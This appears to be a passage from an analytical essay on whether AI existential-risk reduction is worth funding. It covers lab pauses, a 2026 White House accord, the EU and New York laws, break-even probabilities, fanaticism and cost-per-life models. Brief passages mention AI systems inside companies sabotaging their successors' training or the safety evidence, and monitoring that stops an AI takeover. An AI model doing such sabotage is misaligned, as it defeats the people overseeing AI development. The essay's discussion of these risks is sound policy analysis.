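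Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer can propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body intended to keep the company to its public mission. The changelog had reached nine versions by July 2026, or about one revision every four months. Some revisions strengthened the policy. In April, for example, Anthropic gave the trust power to approve the outside experts who review its risk reports and clarified that it remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it.

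Companies paused some of their work in 2026. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI announced a broader halt and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models…*).

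A two-week pause adds almost no exposure to other risks. With other risks at 0.07% a year and an AI risk of 10%, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by 0.0025 percentage points. These pauses were also closer to the kind Bostrom prefers than a fixed delay would be, because the companies responded to evidence from their own systems. But the same companies decided when the evidence was good enough to continue.

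### The White House accord and the first laws

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord that *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all of this.

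Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that it is not legally enforceable. The head of Microsoft attended the meeting but did not sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, so a company could choose a lenient one. The accord may matter more if legislators later turn its measures into law, which the text leaves open.

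Laws are harder to undo, but legislators can still change them quickly. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on companies whose AI is used in "high-risk" areas such as hiring, credit and medical devices. The first of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 and the rest a year later. An amendment postponed those dates to December 2027 and August 2028, and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*).

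Most of these duties have little to do with human extinction, so the delay probably changed existential risk very little. It matters more as an example of how a law can be weakened before anyone has to obey it. The same amendment also banned certain AI-generated sexual images, so legislators were not simply abandoning regulation.

New York's RAISE Act covers developers of the most advanced models and takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*). Unlike the accord, it will bind companies whether or not they agree to it. But a future legislature could repeal it, or Congress could override it with a weaker national law.

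| Measure | Who can reverse it | How easily |
|---|---|---|
| A company's pause | The company's managers | They can decide in a day |
| The White House accord | Each company that signed | It can stop complying without a legal penalty |
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic's board | It has to consult the trust and publish the change |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state legislature and governor, or Congress | They need to pass an ordinary law |
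| The EU's high-risk duties | The European Parliament and the member governments | Both have to agree to a new law |

All these examples come from a period of about three years, which is far too short to show whether any of them could last for centuries. Suppose one law has an even chance of lasting ten years and another has an even chance of lasting 1,000, and each law's chance of repeal stays constant from year to year. The first has an 81% chance of surviving its first three years and the second has a 99.8% chance, so surviving that long is only weak evidence that a law is of the more durable kind.

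An early repeal is much more informative, because it is about 90 times as likely for the first law as for the second. Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge and Europe's postponement are therefore some evidence that present commitments are fragile. But these two cases are not a random sample, because reversals attract more attention than rules that stay in place.

### Rules that need to last only through the transition

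A temporary rule can lower risk permanently if the period of greatest danger is short. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy describes AI systems that work inside an AI company and might interfere with the training of their successors, or with the evidence about whether those successors are safe. Such interference could permanently raise the chance of a later catastrophe. A law requiring close supervision of these systems might matter for only a few years, until researchers had a better way to verify the systems' goals. But if the law prevented one successful act of sabotage, every later generation of AI would be safer.

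Such a rule still has to be in force when highly capable AI arrives. Suppose legislators pass it in 2026 and there is a 20% chance each year that they repeal it. It then has a 41% chance of lasting until 2030, Kokotajlo's median date for AI that matches top experts, and a 7% chance of lasting until 2038, Ord's median for transformative AI. If having the rule in force would cut the risk of catastrophe from such AI to 8% from 10%, passing it lowers the expected risk by about 0.8 percentage points if the AI arrives in 2030 and 0.14 points if it arrives in 2038.

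By contrast, a rule with an even chance of lasting 1,000 years can have no more than a 0.07% chance of repeal each year. Halving the yearly chance of repeal from 20% to 10% would be far too little for that, but it would raise the rule's chance of lasting until 2038 from 7% to 28%. So ordinary political improvements, such as support from several parties, could make a large difference for the transition.

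If AI is a recurring danger, each later generation will need its own rules, unless the first rules help produce aligned AI that protects people afterwards.

Legislators could also write a rule that takes effect only when a particular event happens. MacAskill suggests that countries could agree now on limits to the ownership of resources in space that would apply only once AI had begun to improve itself very rapidly. Governments might accept a restriction more readily if it does not yet bind them. They would need to define the event clearly, because a government that stood to lose from the restriction would deny that the event had occurred.

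### The case for commitments that expire

Once AGI can enforce a treaty or constitution indefinitely, a mistake in it could become permanent. MacAskill therefore proposes that every major new law or institution should expire, perhaps after 20 years, unless people vote to renew it.

Thomas Jefferson made a similar proposal in a letter to James Madison. He argued that the earth belongs to the living, that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years, and that enforcing one for longer is an act of force, not of right.

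MacAskill's more recent example is Intelsat, an international project that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The countries involved began with interim agreements. After five years they started negotiating permanent ones, which came into force four years later. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, since they knew they could ask for changes.

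A fixed number of years may be the wrong way to set how long a law lasts if AI makes the world change faster. If research went ten times faster, 20 years would bring as many discoveries as two centuries at today's rate. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world had carried out a certain amount of computation. Officials would need a reliable way to measure that computation, which could be difficult if countries hid their computers.

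He thinks temporary commitments suit questions nobody yet knows how to answer, such as which rights to give AI systems and how to divide resources in space. They might also suit the rules for an international project to build AGI. A permanent answer to any of these would give a lot of power to people who understood the problem poorly.

Expiry dates are riskier for a ban on building dangerous systems than for a constitution. A constitution that expires too early may cause confusion, but people can usually write another one. If a ban lapses even once, somebody could build a system that nobody can control afterwards. Suppose a ban expires every five years and has an 80% chance of renewal each time. It would have a 33% chance of surviving five renewals.

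A permanent ban also has a serious drawback. Bostrom fears that a pause meant to be brief could gradually become permanent and prevent people from ever getting the benefits of superintelligence. An expiry date would force governments to reconsider the pause. They could also agree to end it only when independent tests show that AI risk has fallen below a stated level, and require a public vote every few years on whether that level is still right. If the vote were late or inconclusive, the pause would stay in force.

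## Does the long-run case rest on a very small probability?

Nobody knows whether existential risk will fall after this century, or how far. Anyone deciding whether to support AI safety work therefore has to consider both futures in which it falls to almost nothing and futures in which it stays high. If a lasting fall is very unlikely, most of the work's expected value may come from a small chance of an enormous benefit. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let tiny probabilities of enormous value decide what to do, and many think it is a mistake.

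### The break-even probability

Suppose the risk is r this century, and there is a probability q that it then falls to r<sub>l</sub> and stays there. Otherwise it remains at r forever. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. Surviving is worth v/r<sub>l</sub> if the risk falls and v/r if it doesn't, so on average the cut is worth

fv × [(1 − q) + q × r/r<sub>l</sub>].

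The term 1 − q covers the futures in which the risk never falls, where the cut is worth only fv. The long-run term, q × r/r<sub>l</sub>, is larger once q exceeds roughly r<sub>l</sub>/r. If the risk is 20% now, this threshold is 0.05% for a later risk of 0.01%, and 5% for a later risk of 1%.

The table gives the value of cutting a 20% risk by a tenth for this century only.

| Later risk per century | Break-even | q = 1% | q = 10% | q = 50% |
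|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.12v | 0.29v | 1.05v |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.3v | 2.1v | 10v |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 2.1v | 20v | 100v |
| 1 in a million | 0.0005% | 200v | 2,000v | 10,000v |

When q is at the break-even, the long-run part only doubles the value of the cut, to about 0.2v, which is not astronomical. For the cut to be worth 1,000 times as much as it would be at constant risk, q has to be about 1,000 times the break-even. That is 50% if the later risk is 0.01%, and 0.5% if it is one in a million.

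A longer period of danger raises the break-even probability, because humanity also has to survive the rest of that period. If the risk is 20% per century, the break-even is about seven times as high with ten dangerous centuries as with one, and about 70 times as high with 20. If the later risk is 1% per century, 20 dangerous centuries raise the break-even above 100%, so even certainty that the risk will fall would not be enough.

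### Why the safest futures dominate the average

In reality, the risk might fall to any of many levels. The next table uses invented probabilities for four of them, again with a 20% risk this century.

| Risk after this century | Probability | Value of the cut if so | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 20% | 90% | fv | 0.9fv |
| 1% | 9% | 20fv | 1.8fv |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 2,000fv | 18fv |
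| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 200,000fv | 200fv |

The average is about 221fv, and nine tenths of it comes from the least likely row. The value of the future depends on 1/r<sub>l</sub>, which is very large when r<sub>l</sub> is tiny. Averaging the four levels of risk first, which gives 18%, would therefore wrongly value the cut at only 1.1fv.

If humanity is still here after 100 dangerous centuries, the risk almost certainly did not stay at 20%, so people should also expect less risk from then on. With the probabilities in the table, the expected risk in the next century would by then be below 1%, and after 1,000 centuries about 0.01%. Shulman cites the climate economist Martin Weitzman for a similar result about interest rates. When the right rate is uncertain, the lowest plausible one determines how much the distant future counts. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay on the EA Forum,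 therefore argues that treating the risk as a fixed yearly rate would be right only if we were sure it was fixed.

But the same mathematics makes the average very sensitive to tiny probabilities. Adding a one-in-a-million chance that the risk falls to one in a trillion per century raises the average from 221fv to about 200,000fv. Nobody can say whether that chance is one in a million or one in a billion, which would raise the average to only about 420fv.

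### Eighteen premises

Rethink Priorities tried to list everything that would have to be true for aligned AI to end the danger and make reducing existential risk overwhelmingly valuable. The list has 18 premises in four groups.

| Group | Number | What the premises claim |
|---|---|---|
| High risk now | 6 | Misaligned AI could permanently disempower humanity, and other dangers will not destroy us before aligned AI arrives |
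| Much lower risk later | 5 | Aligned AI can control the other dangers and stays aligned and out of the wrong hands, and no unforeseen danger defeats it |
| A big, good future | 5 | AI creates a great deal of value, human, animal and digital lives go well enough, and no aliens interfere |
| Moral framework | 2 | Value adds up across lives, and lives do not count for much less because they are far in the future |

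If each of the 18 premises has an independent 50% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is 0.00038%. If each has a 75% chance, it is 0.56%. David Bernard, who wrote the report, thinks it is reasonable to give this version of the time of perils a low probability. He says that anyone who justified the work by this version alone would have to be comfortable acting on a chance below 1%.

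The long-run part exceeds the one-century part only if the later risk is below about 0.11% per century when q is 0.56%, or below about one in 1.3 million per century when q is 0.00038%.

That comparison is too harsh because q is only the chance that the risk falls. Doubts about whether AI is dangerous now already lower r, and doubts about the quality of the future or about moral theory affect how much survival is worth. Only the five premises in the second row are about whether the risk falls. At 50% each, the chance that all five are true is 3.1%, about 60 times the break-even for a later risk of 0.01%.

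The premises are also correlated, as Bernard acknowledges. AI that can prevent engineered pandemics is more likely to be able to stop hostile AI too. Suppose the world has an even chance of being favourable. If it is, each premise has a 90% chance of being true, and if it isn't, each has a 10% chance. Every premise still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance that all five are true is 30%, compared with 3.1% if they were independent. The chance that all 18 are true is 7.5%, about 20,000 times higher than if they were independent.

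Bernard warns that his calculation is open to the "multiple stage fallacy". This means dividing a claim into many steps and giving each a middling probability, without asking how likely each step would be if the earlier ones were true.

The argument may not need every premise either. One reader pointed out that it could still hold if other dangers were negligible, as long as the danger from AI was not, and Bernard agreed. Another argued that someone who cares only about existing people might still value survival enormously if medicine could extend their lives enough. In his replies, Bernard reduced the list to four broad claims, matching the four groups. He was least sure that risk would fall far enough, and he thought the least plausible premise was probably that there are no unforeseen dangers.

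There may also be routes to safety that do not depend on AI, such as economic growth and settling space. Each adds something to q, but both would probably take many centuries.

Shulman, the EA Forum commenter who gave seven reasons to expect the risk to approach zero, is much more hopeful. He puts the chance of lasting safety above 50%, partly because he expects the world to keep changing until it settles into something stable. Extinction is stable too, so humanity's long-run survival depends on which comes first. If each dangerous century has a 20% chance of catastrophe and a separate 5% chance of reaching safety, humanity has a 20% chance of becoming safe before it is destroyed. For Shulman's figure to hold, safety would have to be at least as likely as catastrophe in each century.

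A probability of a few per cent is therefore easier to defend than either 0.00038% or 50%. It is well above the break-even probability if the later risk is 0.01%, but not if the later risk is 1%.

### Chance events that cancel the effect

Even if safety work prevents extinction, later events could cancel the effect. Christian Tarsney models this possibility in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* by comparing two uses of $1 million. Spending it on public health in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Spending it to reduce existential risk, such as through research into dangerous new pathogens, would slightly raise the chance that an intelligent civilisation exists 1,000 years from now.

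After those 1,000 years, two kinds of event can cancel the benefit. A later catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that the money helped to save. Or, if humanity had died out, another species or aliens might have taken its place. In either case it no longer matters whether the work succeeded. If such events happen at a yearly rate k, the chance that none has happened after t years is e<sup>−kt</sup>. The value of the work is

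p × ∫ (E + S × n<sub>t</sub>) × e<sup>−kt</sup> dt.

Here p is the increase in the chance of surviving the first 1,000 years. E is the yearly value of life on Earth, S is the yearly value of life around each settled star, and n<sub>t</sub> is the number of stars people have reached by time t. The integral adds up the value of every later year, weighted by the chance that the benefit still exists.

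Tarsney chooses cautious numbers for most of these. He supposes that all of humanity, working on survival for 1,000 years, could raise the chance of success by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about two trillionths of that labour, so p is 1 in 50 trillion. He also assumes that Earth provides 6 billion years of healthy life a year and each settled star provides 300 million, and that settlers begin to leave in 1,000 years and travel at a tenth of the speed of light.

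With these numbers, existential risk work is better than public health if k is below 0.000135 a year, or about 1.3% per century. If humanity never leaves the solar system, k has to be below 0.000000012 a year, or about one in a million per century. The table gives the value of existential risk work as a multiple of that of the public health spending.

| Yearly rate of cancelling events | People settle space | People stay on Earth |
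|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 100 million | 449 billion | 1.2 |

In the first three rows, if cancelling events are ten times rarer, settling space is worth about 10,000 times as much, because civilisation lasts ten times as long and can reach 1,000 times as many stars in that time.

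The discouraging figures for staying on Earth depend heavily on p. Another estimate that Tarsney cites implies that $1 million could raise the chance of survival by 1 in 10 million. At that value of p, the work would be about 60 times as good as public health even if people stayed on Earth and k were 1 in 1,000 a year.

Tarsney then allows for uncertainty. He thinks it would be overconfident to give large-scale space settlement less than a 1 in 1,000 chance, or to give less than a 1 in 1,000 chance that k would be at most one in a million if settlement happened. If both chances are at least 1 in 1,000, the work is worth at least 47 times as much as public health. If he adds a 1% chance of much faster travel and a one-in-a-million chance that each star supports an immense population of digital minds, the figure rises to 160 billion.

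A reviewer objected that the chance of either addition might be as low as 10<sup>−1000</sup>. Tarsney thinks that is overconfident, but he admits that such judgements are partly subjective. He also worries about fanaticism, because on some plausible views the advantage over public health could disappear if we ignored outcomes with a combined probability of around 10<sup>−18</sup>. On more optimistic views, we might have to ignore a probability of 10<sup>−8</sup> or more before it disappeared.

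In his model, the effects of preventing extinction may also last longer than those of reforming a government. A later government could undo the reform, or introduce it anyway if the first attempt failed. Extinction is much harder to reverse, and people would not have to secure their survival again unless a new danger appeared. For this reason, Tarsney concludes that work on existential risk may be worth more than work on institutions or values.

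### Does the effect fade to nothing?

Vasco Grilo, who writes on the EA Forum, goes further in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*. He argues that preventing extinction in the next few decades makes almost worthless futures less likely, but need not make astronomically valuable ones noticeably more likely. Most of the probability taken from the almost worthless futures might go to futures that are only slightly better, such as one in which the last human dies in 2050 instead of 2049.

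He compares this to losing a pen. If you leave your desk for ten minutes and come back to find the pen gone, it is probably still in your home. You would not think it equally likely to be anywhere within 180 million kilometres, the distance light travels in that time. Similarly, he expects an intervention to shift probability between futures of similar value. He adds that the measurable effects of global health programmes fade over time, and that people who define a reduction in risk as permanent still have to show that some real project achieves one.

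The pen stays nearby because nothing carries it far away. But a single event can decide between extinction and a very long history, so futures that are similar in value aren't always causally close, and futures that are causally close can differ greatly in value. If a pilot prevents a crash, for example, the passengers can expect to live for decades, not one more day.

Suppose safety work cuts this century's risk from 20% to 18% and changes nothing else. The chance of survival rises from 80% to 82%, so every future in which we survive the century becomes 2.5% more likely. If an astronomically valuable future had a 1% chance, it now has a 1.025% chance. The increase is small, but nothing makes it shrink as the value of the future grows.

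Grilo's objection is stronger if the work saves humanity mainly in worlds that remain unusually dangerous. For example, a monitoring system might stop one AI takeover, but a careless developer might release an equally dangerous system a month later. If the worlds that the work saves have a 1% chance of lasting safety, and other surviving worlds have a 10% chance, the work's long-run value is a tenth of what the simple calculation gives. The effect can still last, but q should be the chance of lasting safety in the worlds that the work saves.

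Grilo also thinks that if people died out, other intelligent beings would very probably replace them. In Tarsney's model, this replacement is one of the cancelling events, and its importance depends on its yearly rate. If a new species took tens of millions of years to evolve, it would cancel little of the value within the first million years.

### Safety for the world and the difference one person makes

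The chance that the world becomes safe could be 10% or 50%, but the chance that a particular donation prevents the catastrophe is almost certainly tiny. So a person might reject the case for donating as fanatical and still think humanity has a good chance of a long future.

In *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023), the philosopher Petra Kosonen examines what happens if we ignore small probabilities. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, she uses an example to explain why people want to ignore them. A stranger offers to use magic to give you an immense reward in return for your money. You are nearly sure he is lying, but if he promises enough, multiplying the reward by its tiny probability suggests you should pay.

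People who want to avoid this have to choose a threshold. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man will die on a given day. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. The philosopher Bradley Monton ignores anything less likely than about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance that a fair coin lands tails 51 times in a row.

If people apply the threshold to the state of the world, the long-run case usually still holds. A 3% chance of lasting safety is above all three thresholds, while a chance of 0.00038%, or about 1 in 262,000, is above only Monton's.

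Ignoring unlikely outcomes one at a time is a problem because any outcome becomes unlikely if it is described in enough detail. Extinction between one and two o'clock on a particular afternoon is very unlikely, even if extinction this century is quite likely. Kosonen considers a better rule, tail discounting, which orders all possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end.

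Tail discounting may exclude the most extreme futures from the calculation, such as trillions of digital minds around distant stars. But it does not exclude extinction in the near future if there is a reasonable chance of both a worse outcome, such as lasting misery, and a better one, so a small change in the chance of extinction still counts. Kosonen calculates that, even without space settlement or digital minds, spending $10,000 on AI safety would do more good than spending it on bednets against malaria if humanity could expect to survive another 265 years. That assumes $1 billion would lower the risk from AI by 1%, for which there is no direct evidence.

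Under a different rule, you ignore small chances of making a difference. There are three possibilities: an AI catastrophe happens whatever you do, your work prevents it, or it would not have happened even without your work. If the chance that your work prevents it is below the threshold, you treat that chance as zero. The table gives this chance if $1 billion removes 1% of the AI risk and smaller sums remove proportionally less.

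| Amount spent | If AI risk is 0.1% | If AI risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| $1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in a million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

Under Buffon's threshold or Condorcet's, a donor with $10,000 would ignore AI safety and buy bednets, however likely the world is to become safe. Under Monton's threshold, the donation would count. A foundation with $1 billion would pass Buffon's threshold if the AI risk is 10%, but not if it is 0.1%. The chance of both preventing a catastrophe and securing a long future is smaller still, because it is the chance of preventing a catastrophe multiplied by q.

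### Seatbelts and asteroids

*Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an EA Forum post, points out that people routinely guard against one-in-a-million risks. That is roughly the chance of dying on a 500-mile drive, and nobody thinks it fanatical to wear a seatbelt. Kokotajlo (2018) adds in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* that it is hard to find a rule that rejects the usual long-term projects but still allows people to wear seatbelts, vote or build safer nuclear reactors. But he also thinks it naive to say that existential risk should come before everything else even if the chance of preventing extinction were one in a quadrillion.

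The seatbelt comparison works best for the habit of always wearing one. Someone who drives 500,000 miles in a lifetime has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying on the road, so always wearing a seatbelt has a fair chance of mattering, even though wearing it on any one trip does not. A donor gives far fewer times than a driver drives, and a $10,000 donation is at best a hundred times less likely to make the difference than a driver is to die on a single trip.

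Kosonen replies by considering what many people can achieve together. In her example, an asteroid will hit the Earth unless somebody stops it. A million people each have a launcher with a 1 in 100,000 chance of destroying it, and firing costs a little money. By Buffon's threshold, each of them should ignore the chance of success and save the money. If nobody fires, everybody dies, although firing together would have given them a 99.995% chance of survival. She concludes that people who ignore small probabilities should ask whether the group has a reasonable chance of making a difference.

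A commenter on the EA Forum's *Summary* of her paper sees no good reason for someone who judges acts by their consequences to do this. The donor can choose whether to give $10,000, which changes the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion, but cannot choose what everyone else does or how big the whole field is.

Kosonen discusses two theories that might justify counting the group. Under rule utilitarianism, people should follow the rule that would have the best results if everybody followed it, and a rule that lets the asteroid hit clearly wouldn't. Under evidential decision theory, a donor's choice is evidence about what similar people will choose, so it can count for more than its direct effect. Both theories are controversial. It may be simpler to stop ignoring small probabilities when the evidence for them is good, as it is for the launchers but not for the stranger's magic.

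A government or large foundation can choose whether to spend $1 billion, so it does not face the same problem. It could have good reason to fund the field even under a rule by which each small donor should give elsewhere.

Adding up individual chances also assumes that people's efforts are at least partly independent. If all the launchers use the same faulty guidance system, they will all miss. Similarly, a thousand alignment researchers who rely on the same mistaken theory may be little more likely to prevent a catastrophe than ten would be.

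## Is AI safety work worthwhile if it protects only one century?

Even if AI safety work lowers the risk of catastrophe for this century only, and we ignore everybody born in the distant future, it may still save people alive now, along with their children and grandchildren.

### Counting expected deaths

About 8 billion people are alive today. Work that lowers the chance that they all die by 0.01 percentage points will almost certainly save no one, but its 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone amounts to 800,000 lives saved in expectation.

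People now alive have about 40 years left on average. Muñoz Morán counts each of those years as 0.85 of a healthy year, so the 800,000 lives are worth 27 million healthy years. If people born later this century count too, the same cut in risk is worth 68 million healthy years, about two and a half times as much.

The cost of saving a life depends on how high the AI risk is and how much the spending reduces it. The table shows the cost per expected life saved for a $1 billion programme.

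| AI risk this century | Removes 1% of the risk | Removes 0.1% | Removes 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $125 | $1,250 | $12,500 |
| 1% | $1,250 | $12,500 | $125,000 |
| 0.1% | $12,500 | $125,000 | $1.25 million |

If the same reduction costs $10 billion, every figure is ten times higher. Some of the risk may also be impossible for any programme to remove, perhaps because it comes from developers who ignore safety research. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, and the money removes 1% of that fifth, saving a life costs five times as much as in the first column.

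Tarsney's figure for public health in poor countries, $100 for a year of healthy life, comes to about $3,400 for a person with 40 years left. Only three of the nine entries are cheaper. To prefer AI safety to public health, a donor who counts only people now alive therefore has to believe that the risk is fairly high or that the work is very effective. Governments of rich countries pay far more than $3,400 to save one of their own citizens, so the comparison is much more favorable to AI safety for them.

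### What government cost-benefit analysis recommends

American agencies put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,180 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $11.8 million to save one life in expectation. The US Department of Transportation used that value for 2021, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so counting only their lives multiplies every figure in the table by about 24. Eight of the nine figures would still be below $11.8 million a life.

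Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this method to catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people. They combine Ord's estimates for AI and engineered pandemics with his 5% estimate for full-scale nuclear war, which gives a total risk of about 17% over a century. If every decade is equally dangerous, the risk in the next decade is 1.85%. An average American then has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

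They propose measures including prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, wastewater monitoring for new diseases, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

A catastrophe of this size would kill at least five ninths of the world's people, so the package saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost now and gets the whole benefit in ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion. About 80% of that, $517 billion, goes to Americans who were already alive in 2025, so the package passes the test even if the government gives no weight to foreigners and later generations.

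These assumptions are cautious. Shulman and Thornley think the package would more likely reduce the risk by about 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest part of the argument is its estimate of the package's effect. To defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points, they ask readers to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours, and say it seems plausible that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. This clarifies the claim but gives no evidence for it. The package would still break even if it lowered the risk by only 0.06 points, about a thirtieth of the risk they assume for the decade.

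The calculation is also of little use for judging AI work in particular, because AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the cost and most of the rest goes to biosecurity. Under the same cautious assumptions, $10 billion for AI would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000, or roughly 1/700 of the decade's AI risk. That is a small reduction, but nobody has shown that the money would achieve it. Ord's 10% estimate also includes futures in which people lose control of the world but survive, so the chance that AI kills 5 billion people may be lower.

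### Jones's model of spending on AI risk

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asks what share of national income should go to AI safety. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%, although he doesn't claim that this was the right amount. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay up to $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, which is more than yearly US GDP per person of about $85,000.

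In his model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of that time AI either kills everybody or does not, and the danger never returns. The chance of extinction is

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ<sub>0</sub> + φδ<sub>0</sub>e<sup>−αx</sup>.

Here x is spending on safety, δ<sub>0</sub> is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α measures how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. In the baseline case, δ<sub>0</sub> is 1%, half of that is removable, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The calculation gives no weight to future generations.

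Jones finds that the best policy in this case is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows what happens when he changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Initial risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
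| A year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

More effective spending can lower the bill, because people need less of it to do most of the job.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen settings, including an initial risk between 0% and 2%. On average, the best policy was to spend 8.1% of GDP. In 65% of the simulations, the best policy was to spend at least 1%, but in 33% it was to spend nothing, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. When he allowed risks of up to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson 2026). In an interview with Gilson for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending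 now".

The percentages look too high for the assumptions behind them. Jones calculates that eliminating a 1% risk is worth about 1.2 years of GDP, or 12% a year for ten years. Yet the baseline policy costs 15.8% of GDP a year and removes only a third of the risk, or about $40 million per life. The equations in his March 2025 draft appear to include the effect of ten years' spending but the cost of only one. If the cost of all ten years is included, the best policy in the baseline case is to spend nothing, and spending 15.8% is optimal only if the initial risk is 10%.

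His simpler argument from the value of a life does not have this problem. Spending 1% of GDP for ten years costs about $8,500 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by roughly 0.1 percentage points. On his baseline assumptions about effectiveness, it would lower a 1% risk by only 0.03 points, but a 10% risk by 0.3 points. Large spending is therefore easy to justify on Ord's estimate of the risk, and much harder to justify on the 1% that Jones uses.

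### Disputed risks and unmeasured effects

Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives reasons to doubt these estimates in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. He says that people judge small probabilities badly and that their answers can change with the wording. He also quotes a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, who complained that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer" point of view.

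Lashkari finds it unclear what spending on AI safety would buy. During the pandemic, people knew what they were giving up and which deaths they hoped to prevent. AI safety has no similarly clear list of things to buy, and many proposed measures would also slow AI development. He puts total investment in AI at about 1% of American GDP at the time, so Jones's average of 8.1% would have meant spending about eight times as much on safety as on AI itself. It is hard to believe that such a small field could have used that much money well.

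Researchers can measure whether a training method makes a model less deceptive in a test, as Chen and colleagues did, but nobody knows how to convert such a result into percentage points of extinction risk. An estimate of the cost per life saved could therefore be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

In *Existential AI risk* (2025), the economist Judith Chevalier questions the value placed on a life in this setting by looking at what the United States has paid for protection against asteroids. She generously estimates that it spent $3 billion and halved a risk of about 2.4 in a million per year. Over ten years, that saves about 4,000 Americans in expectation, at roughly $0.75 million each, compared with Jones's figure of $7.5 million for the same horizon.

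People may spend little on asteroid defence because they care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or because they find very small risks hard to judge. The second explanation seems more likely, because asteroid defence is popular: in a 2023 survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not do it. But the standard value of a life is based on what people are willing to pay, so their low spending on asteroids is some evidence against applying that value to extinction.

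Like Thorstad, Chevalier expects each country to leave others to pay for prevention. This is a reason to doubt that governments will spend enough, but it also strengthens the case for sharing the cost. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a $1 trillion measure that would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries.

### What AI could do for people now alive

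AI might also save lives, and slowing it down would delay that benefit. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked how much risk people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. He found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer. This is because extra years of life can directly offset the years that people might lose, while extra income adds less and less to a rich person's welfare.

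Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. In their model, a planner acting for all of humanity would pay a lot to lower the risk, and might refuse to build advanced AI at all if some risk remained. If growing consumption can raise welfare without limit, the planner would build it despite the risk, but would still pay for safety. "The AI Dilemma", an EA Forum commentary on Jones's 2024 paper, extends his model so that people can pause to work on safety and the economy can grow without advanced AI. Both changes weaken the case for accepting a high risk.

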